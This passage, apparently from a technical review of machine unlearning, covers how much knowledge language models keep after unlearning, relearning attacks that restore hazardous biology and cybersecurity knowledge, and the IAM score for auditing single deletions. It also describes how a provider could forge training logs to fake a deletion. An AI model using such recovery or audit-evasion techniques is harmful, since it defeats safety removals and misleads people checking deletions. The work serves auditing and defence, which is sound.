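The knowledge is also hard to call intact because coefficients depend on the keys, which are weights too. If no question about Harry Potter can activate a value vector, that vector is of little use for answering such questions. Whether the fact still counts as stored depends largely on how easily the model can be made to retrieve it, and restoration from a copy of the original model doesn't measure that.

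The sample was also small, with two models, two losses and 20 concepts. All the concepts were famous and appeared in a great many training documents. The experiment did not test private details from a single page, memorised passages of novels or technical knowledge about weapons, which models may store differently. Hong and colleagues called for evaluations that measure both how much of the target knowledge remains in all of a model's parameters and how the model retrieves it, and several groups have since worked on this.

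### Looking inside the unlearned model

One way around the objection is to look for the answer in the unlearned model's hidden states. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder at each layer to turn hidden states into answers. They trained the decoders on part of the forget set and tested them on the rest. In one case, an unlearned Llama 2 model gave the wrong year for a party described in a news article, but the decoder at layer 28 recovered the right year, 2005. The model's last layer is 31, so this example fits the finding that suppression happens near the end. Across three benchmarks, they found that much of the target information survived in the hidden states.

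They also prove that such a gap is possible. A model computes its logits from the last hidden state $R$ as $WR + b$. If moving $R$ in some direction $v$ raises every logit by the same amount, the output probabilities do not change. The hidden state can therefore carry any amount of information along $v$ without affecting the output. The evidence that this actually happens comes from the decoders.

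*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that hidden states before and after unlearning stay very similar for the first two thirds of the layers and then diverge sharply. But *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found that unlearning worked poorly when only the last two layers were updated, so changes to earlier weights probably help produce the divergence in later layers.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, reversed the direction of patching, which avoids giving the unlearned model an answer it had lost. They copied hidden states from the unlearned model into the original and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. If the copied states still contain the fact, the original model can use it and the probability barely changes.

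They calibrated the measure with a model trained without the forget set. Let $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ be the fall in the answer's log-probability after patching layer $\ell$ from this retrained model, and $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$ the fall after patching from the unlearned one. The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) for an example is

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}} \, \text{clip}\big(\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}},\, 0,\, 1\big)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}},$$

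where "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and the sums cover only layers where $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model. At one layer in their example, the two falls were 0.299 and 1.299, a ratio of 0.23, so most of the fact was still there.

Lee and colleagues applied the score to 150 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, made with eight methods. The models were meant to forget fictitious authors invented by Maini and colleagues. Depth varied greatly between methods, which complicates the 2024 conclusion. In each method's best configuration, training on "I don't know" answers scored 0.25, Gradient Difference 0.52, NPO 0.62, and DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer 0.69. AltPO, which trains the model towards plausible alternative answers, scored 0.82. That is above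 0.77, the value that best separated models trained with the forget set from models trained without it.

Some fine-tuning therefore removes much more knowledge than a change in the last step would. But the models had learned about these authors in a short round of fine-tuning, and such facts may be easier to remove than knowledge of Harry Potter built up throughout pretraining.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, also claim to have truly removed knowledge by fine-tuning. They trained a model to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about the people it was meant to forget. Afterwards it declined to answer 92.7% of open questions about them, and its multiple-choice answers were close to random. Both tests measure only the model's output, so a model that still stored the facts but had stopped retrieving them could pass.

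### Recovering what a model seemed to forget

Researchers can also test whether knowledge remains by trying to recover it without supplying it to the model. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that unlearned models often stop relying on the important words in a question. When the researchers emphasized those words in the prompt, without changing the weights, the models again gave many of the correct answers. Averaged over six unlearning methods, the recovery rate was 30.7% for questions on the Harry Potter books, 51.2% for news articles and 54.4% for a benchmark on hazardous biology.

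This supports the view that fine-tuning disrupts retrieval, and it needs no activations from the original model. The hazardous-biology figure probably overstates how much knowledge remained, because those questions are multiple-choice and trying several wordings will sometimes produce the right option by luck. Sampling several answers to the original wording recovered 31.3%.

Further training can also bring knowledge back, even when the new training text does not contain it. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found that an unlearned model's resistance to this relearning depends more on which weights moved than on the distance between the original and unlearned weights, which had been proposed as a predictor. The gradient for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to its input activation, so training on harmless text hardly changes weights used only for the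 forgotten material, and edits to those weights should survive.

Their score, FRAG, is high when unlearning changes weights important for the forget set and spares those important for the retain set. Over 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with the amount of knowledge recovered was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. They also used this idea to build a method that sets selected weights to zero. On a benchmark of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, it lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and the score was 41.7% after further training on harmless data. With a method called RMU, the score fell to 47.9% and then rose to 55.2%.

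The result is a real improvement, but 41.7% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The treated model's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 78.8% to 66.8% and only partly recovered with further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a related explanation of why relearning works. Most methods change the dominant directions in a model's hidden states, which further training easily restores, and leave the minor ones almost untouched. A method that targets the minor directions reduced recovery of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge.

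### Editing the value vectors directly

If fine-tuning leaves value vectors unchanged, an obvious response is to edit them. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, including Yihuai Hong, the first author of the 2024 study, did this in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) with a method called PISCES. A single value vector often mixes several concepts, so PISCES uses a separate network called a sparse autoencoder to split it into more interpretable features. It then suppresses the features tied to the target concept and rebuilds the vector from the rest.

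On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, PISCES cut accuracy on the target concepts to 7.7% of its original level. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then trained the model further on text about each concept, after filtering out passages that answered the test questions. Accuracy returned to 65% of the original, compared with 93% to 103% for the four other methods. Editing the value vectors seems to remove more than those methods do, but much of the knowledge survived, either in features the autoencoder failed to separate or in parts of the model PISCES does not edit, such as attention. The account of feed-forward layers as the memory is therefore incomplete.

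Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edited value vectors only to stop a model from continuing a given opening with memorised text. They tested 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduced closely. With at most five vector updates per passage, 24.45% of the passages were still recoverable when the team generated 21 continuations in different ways. With up to 20 updates, only 2.05% were. However, the stronger edits spoiled 53% of previously correct predictions in other contexts that needed the same words, compared with 19% for the weaker edits. Damage also grew as the team kept more edits in the same model, and rose sharply by 100 passages.

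### Copyright and hazardous knowledge

Hakimi and colleagues state that their method suppresses a passage but does not establish that the information is gone. This may still be very useful to a publisher whose complaint is that a model recites its books. That usefulness depends on thorough testing, since only 14.5% of the passages came back when the model always chose its most likely next token, compared with 24.45% when generation was more varied. The method also leaves paraphrases and plot summaries untouched. A request to remove everything a model has learned about a series of novels is much harder to meet. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter, and recovered part of what it had apparently lost by changing only the prompt.

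Unlearning has to meet a higher standard for hazardous knowledge, because the people of most concern will actively try to recover it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places most gradient-based methods at the lowest of three levels of forgetting, where the model no longer produces the material under ordinary prompting but may still hold it. That protection is useful when a company keeps the weights private and can monitor the model's use. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, and the developer can't take them back if the knowledge returns. Resistance to relearning is then a better measure of safety than the unlearned model's answers, and by that measure even the stronger methods left a substantial part of the knowledge in place.

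## Measuring how completely one example has been unlearned

Someone who asks a company to delete a photograph or a medical record wants to know how completely that one item has been unlearned, which they can't learn from an average over the whole forget set. The lab's 2025 method, Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM), scores each training example separately. It builds on membership inference attacks, which test whether a given example was in a model's training data.

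### Membership inference and its limits

Membership inference works because models usually give the right answer a higher probability on examples they were trained on. But a high probability alone doesn't reliably show that an example was in the training data, because models also give the right answer a high probability on easy examples that weren't.

Attackers therefore train *shadow models* on similar data to imitate the target model. Some of these, called IN models, are trained on the example being tested, and the rest, called OUT models, are not. If the target's response to the example is more like those of the IN models, the attacker guesses that the target was trained on it too. LiRA and RMIA are two of the strongest attacks of this kind. Researchers often use them to test unlearning, and count an example as removed once the attack no longer classifies it as training data.

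*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* gives three reasons why membership inference attacks work badly for this. First, the attacks that need less compute train only OUT models and tend to mistake easy examples for training data, so after unlearning it can look as if deletion failed. Second, the stronger attacks also train IN models for each example they test. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025) puts full LiRA at about 4.8 GPU-hours per example on small images, and a provider with that much compute could retrain instead. Third, the attacks give only a yes-or-no result, which suits exact unlearning, but an approximate method can leave part of an example's influence in place.

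IAM instead estimates a membership score $s$ between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the model responds to the example as a model that has fully fitted it would, and a score of 0 means it relies only on what it learned from other data. *Unlearning completeness* is $1 - s$. *Under-unlearning* is when a removed example's score stays above 0, and *over-unlearning* is when a retained example's score drops below 1.

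### How IAM scores an example

IAM compares the unlearned model with the original model, which had fitted the example, and with at least one OUT model. The provider already has the original, so it serves as a free IN model. From each model IAM takes the probability $p$ of the example's correct label and turns it into a response:

$$r = -\log(-\log p).$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a response of 0.37, 0.99 gives 4.60 and 0.999 gives 6.91. An increase of only 0.009 in probability, from 0.99 to 0.999, therefore raises the response by 2.31. This helps distinguish models on easy examples, where they are all confident and their probabilities differ only slightly.

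The stretching goes too far as $p$ nears 1, where $r$ grows without limit. Two models that both trained on an example might give it 0.9999 and 0.999999, and their responses would be further apart than those for 0.5 and 0.99. IAM therefore uses a bounded version:

$$\tilde r = -\log\big(\varepsilon_1 - \log(p + \varepsilon_2)\big).$$

With the typical settings $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.00001$, the three responses become 0.35, 3.91 and 4.51, and no response can exceed 4.61.

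IAM then fills in the range between the OUT model's response $\tilde r_{\text{out}}$ and the original's response $\tilde r_{\text{orig}}$ with $m$ evenly spaced levels:

$$r_i = \frac{m-i}{m-1}\,\tilde r_{\text{out}} + \frac{i-1}{m-1}\,\tilde r_{\text{orig}}.$$

Suppose the OUT model gives the right label a probability of 0.5 and the original gives it 0.999. With $m = 5$, the levels are at 0.35, 1.39, 2.43, 3.47 and 4.51. An unlearned model that gives the label 0.9 has a response of 2.16, between the second and third levels. The levels are only averages of two numbers, so computing them doesn't require training intermediate models.

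Different OUT models would respond differently, so IAM treats each level as a distribution. It fits a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. If level $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the probability that a response from that level falls below the unlearned model's response $r'$ is

$$q_i = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(r' - \alpha_i)/\beta_i}\big), \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma_i}{\pi}, \qquad \alpha_i = \mu_i - 0.577\,\beta_i.$$

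IAM leaves out the top level, where every OUT model has the same end point and there is no spread. The membership score is a weighted average of the rest:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i\, q_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i}.$$

Take four levels, with weights 1 to 4, and suppose the probabilities are 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Then

$$s = \frac{1(0.99) + 2(0.9) + 3(0.5) + 4(0.1)}{10} = 0.469,$$

and completeness is 0.531. A plain average would have given a membership score of 0.62. The lowest level gets the least weight because even a model that never saw the example will often land in the middle or upper half of that level, which makes $q_1$ high for no good reason. With only one level, IAM becomes the cheaper form of LiRA, apart from the shape of the distribution. The experiments used $m = 100$.

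A single OUT model gives only one response per example, which is not enough to estimate the variance across models for that example. IAM instead uses the variance of that model's responses across all examples. The theoretical argument for this substitution is that responses are bounded, so both variances have the same upper limit. With the settings above, responses lie between about −2.44 and 4.61, so neither variance can exceed 12.4. That limit is high, and the two variances could still be very different. The experiments support the substitution better, since IAM with one OUT model did better on CIFAR-100 than LiRA and RMIA with more than 100.

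### How well the scores work

Cheng-Long Wang and his co-authors first tested exact unlearning, where it is known which examples the model has unlearned. They retrained models without 500 random examples, or without 10% of one class, and checked whether the removed examples got lower membership scores than the retained ones. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 contain small photographs, and Purchase contains shopping records. The results below are AUCs, which give the chance that a random retained example scores higher than a random removed one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Every method could use one OUT model and the original model.

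| Dataset | Removed | IAM | LiRA | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 random | 67.1% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% of a class | 64.8% | 63.5% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 random | 90.9% | 87.9% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% of a class | 89.4% | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 500 random | 71.0% | 68.5% | 67.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 10% of a class | 71.8% | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| Purchase | 500 random | 60.5% | 54.4% | 57.2% |
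| Purchase | 10% of a class | 67.5% | 61.1% | 67.1% |

IAM beat the better of the two attacks by 0.3 to 3.2 points. The dataset mattered much more. The CIFAR-100 model classified 72% of new images correctly, while the CIFAR-10 and Purchase models classified about 95% of new examples correctly. A model that generalises this well responds to most examples much the same way whether or not it trained on them. On CIFAR-10, IAM put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order, which is too many to reliably judge how completely one person's photograph has been unlearned.

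Partial removal is harder to test because nobody knows the true score of a partly unlearned example. The team trained OUT models further on the original training set until they matched the original model's accuracy, saving 20 checkpoints along the way. As a stand-in for the true score, they assigned every example 1/20 at the first checkpoint, 2/20 at the second, and so on. IAM's rank correlation with these scores was 0.71 on CIFAR-100, 0.65 on CINIC-10, 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on Purchase. LiRA's correlations were 0.64, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.19, in the same order, while RMIA's were negative on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

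This test probably favours IAM. The substitutes move from an OUT model towards the original, which is the path IAM's levels imitate, but real unlearning methods may take a different path. Giving all examples the same score at a checkpoint also ignores that models learn some examples much sooner than others.

The team also fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on BBC news articles published after the model's release, and retrained it without about a third of them. The OUT model was CroissantLLM, a smaller model with a different design and training data. Language models give fairly low probabilities even to text they have trained on, so the team replaced $p$ with $1-p$ and reversed the final score. IAM's AUC was 93.6%, only slightly higher than those of the attacks LiRA (93.0%) and RMIA (92.8%).

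Another test faked unlearning by prompting LLaMA to act as if it had never seen the articles. IAM gave the text an average membership score of 0.90, correctly indicating that it had not been removed. However, the text scored 0.33 even after genuine retraining, far from the ideal of 0. A provider would therefore need to know the typical score after retraining to interpret a score like 0.4.

The 2024 version of *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* used a different score, UnleScore, which needed no shadow models. UnleScore compared each example's change in confidence after unlearning with the changes on data that neither the original nor the unlearned model had trained on. The main metric was the share of removed examples identified when only one retained example in 100,000 was wrongly flagged, and the paper rejected AUC as uninformative for this purpose. The final version relies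 on AUC because a provider needs to rank all examples correctly, not only the clearest cases.

### Which methods removed too little or too much

The team then applied IAM to seven approximate methods, each required to remove a whole class. Such a removal should be easy to measure, since most measures separate a missing class from the rest almost perfectly. The table gives the removed class's average membership score over 100 runs per dataset for CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, and the corresponding averages for the other two datasets.

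| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Forsaken | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| L-Codec | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
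| Fisher Forgetting | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With 0.1 as the limit, five of the seven methods under-unlearned on CIFAR-100 and four on Purchase. Gradient ascent and Forsaken, which adjusts neurons to erase memorised information, failed on every dataset. Fisher Forgetting, which adds carefully chosen noise to the weights, came closest to retraining. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, was nearly as good. Boundary Unlearning did very well on CIFAR-10, with a score of 0.02, but failed on CIFAR-100, with 0.50.

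Over-unlearning was rarer. Retained examples scored only 0.62 to 0.81 after exact retraining, so the team could not treat every score below 1 as damage. They set the limit at 1.5 minus the model's test accuracy, a rule they chose because it worked on retrained models. L-Codec, which updates a selected part of the weights, fell below the limit on CIFAR-100, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.81 for retraining. On Purchase it scored 0.35, compared with 0.62 for retraining. Selective Synaptic Dampening also fell slightly below the limit on Purchase, at 0.50.

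IAM was designed for single examples, but these scores are averages over groups, which can hide large differences between individual images. On CIFAR-100, the scores for gradient ascent had a standard deviation of 0.23 between runs. Results for methods like gradient ascent also depend on how strongly one applies them, so the table ranks particular implementations.

### Can a model's outputs prove removal?

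IAM assumes that the provider is honest. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, consider a provider that wants to claim a deletion without changing its model. Each training step uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples. The provider can search for another batch that lacks the deleted example but has almost the same average gradient, and write that batch into the training log instead. The unchanged model then appears to have been trained without the example, and an inspector who recomputes the steps would find only differences small enough to pass as rounding error.

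Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the weights nor such a log can prove removal, so an auditor has to check the unlearning process. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a given program ran. Their trick depends on choosing batches deliberately, so it does not undermine a definition of exact unlearning that fixes how training draws its batches. But someone who receives only the finished model can't see how the provider drew the batches.

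*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* does not cover deception by providers, who could answer the tester's queries from a different model. This makes IAM mainly an internal check. Honest providers still need measurement, because running an approximate method faithfully does not ensure that it removes anything.

IAM can also fail to detect when unlearning has gone too far, even if no one is cheating. Suppose a model that never saw an example would give its label a probability of 0.5, and unlearning lowers this to 0.0001. The response then falls below every level, so IAM rates the unlearning as almost complete, although a retrained model would respond very differently. The unusually low probability may also reveal that someone asked for the example to be deleted.

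Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, make a related objection to audits based on membership inference, including IAM. These audits are trained to tell training examples from unseen ones, but unlearned examples may resemble neither. The researchers derive an upper limit on the audit's error that grows with this mismatch, so the error could be large, but the limit doesn't show that it is. Their own method estimates what fraction of a removed group looks like unseen data, so it doesn't assess any single example. It also treats the group as a mixture of seen and unseen examples, which is hard to reconcile with their objection.

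The comparison data can also make a test misleading. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned small language models, retrained them without the forget set, and ran a standard membership test on the retrained models. The AUC should have been near 0.5, because these models had never been fine-tuned on the forget set. On one set of book passages it was 0.257, so the test would have rejected a correct deletion. The supposedly unseen passages came from a different pool, labelled by whether the text had probably been in the original pretraining data. The AUC was 0.523 with unused passages from the same pool as the forget set. On a set of scientific papers where the test worked, they tried three approximate unlearning methods, and none passed all their checks for removal, targeted change and preserved performance.

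Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test the unlearning method rather than a single example. They repeatedly include a random half of some candidate batches in a model's training data, unlearn those batches, and guess from the resulting model which ones were included. Frequent correct guesses put a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, the allowed difference from a retrained model. On CIFAR-100 with randomly chosen candidates, the bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent and 81.5 for fine-tuning on retained data, so high that the guarantee is practically worthless.

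The audit gave bounds close to zero for methods with a valid mathematical guarantee, even when the target $\varepsilon$ for one of them was set at 100,000. It is therefore much better at exposing a bad method than at confirming a good one. It also takes dozens of training runs, whereas IAM can reuse one shadow model for many requests.

### What a score means for a privacy request

Gulati and Wunder point out that Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, on erasure, does not specify how to test a trained model for leftover influence. A low IAM score would be relevant evidence. If the provider is honest and the shadow model is suitable, a low score indicates that the model no longer recognises this exact record more strongly than a model never trained on it. It does not show whether the model retains paraphrases, other records on the same person, or information that its outputs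 do not reveal.

Deleting some people's data can also affect the privacy of people who did not request deletion. Gu and colleagues estimated how easily an attacker could identify each training example before and after unlearning. In ordinary models, a small share of the removed examples became easier to identify. In models trained with differential privacy, all the removed examples became safer, but some retained examples exceeded the promised limit on risk. The number of violations is uncertain because the paper sometimes applies that limit to the ratio of correct guesses to false alarms and sometimes to the ratio's logarithm. IAM's test for over-unlearning would not detect this problem, because it flags retained examples whose membership scores have fallen, and these examples had become easier to identify.

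Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a provider should give the user evidence of deletion. They add this to the usual tests of forgetting, preserved ability and resistance to membership inference, and none of the eleven language-model methods they examined passed all four. The evidence they propose is that the probability of the user's text falls more than that of retained text. This shows that the model changed, but not that it matches one retrained without that text. Their remedy can train a model directly to produce this gap. It also keeps using the original model to draft answers, and filters out drafts to which the unlearned model assigns low probability. A user who wanted the company to stop using a model trained on their data would have reason to object to this.

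High scores also need careful interpretation when failed deletions are rare. Suppose one removed record in 101 is still traceable, and a test catches 90% of such records but wrongly flags 10% of the others. For every 101 removed records, the test will average 0.9 correct flags and 10 false ones, so only about 8% of the flagged records are real failures. A provider could still use the flags to decide which records to examine more closely or include in the next round of retraining.
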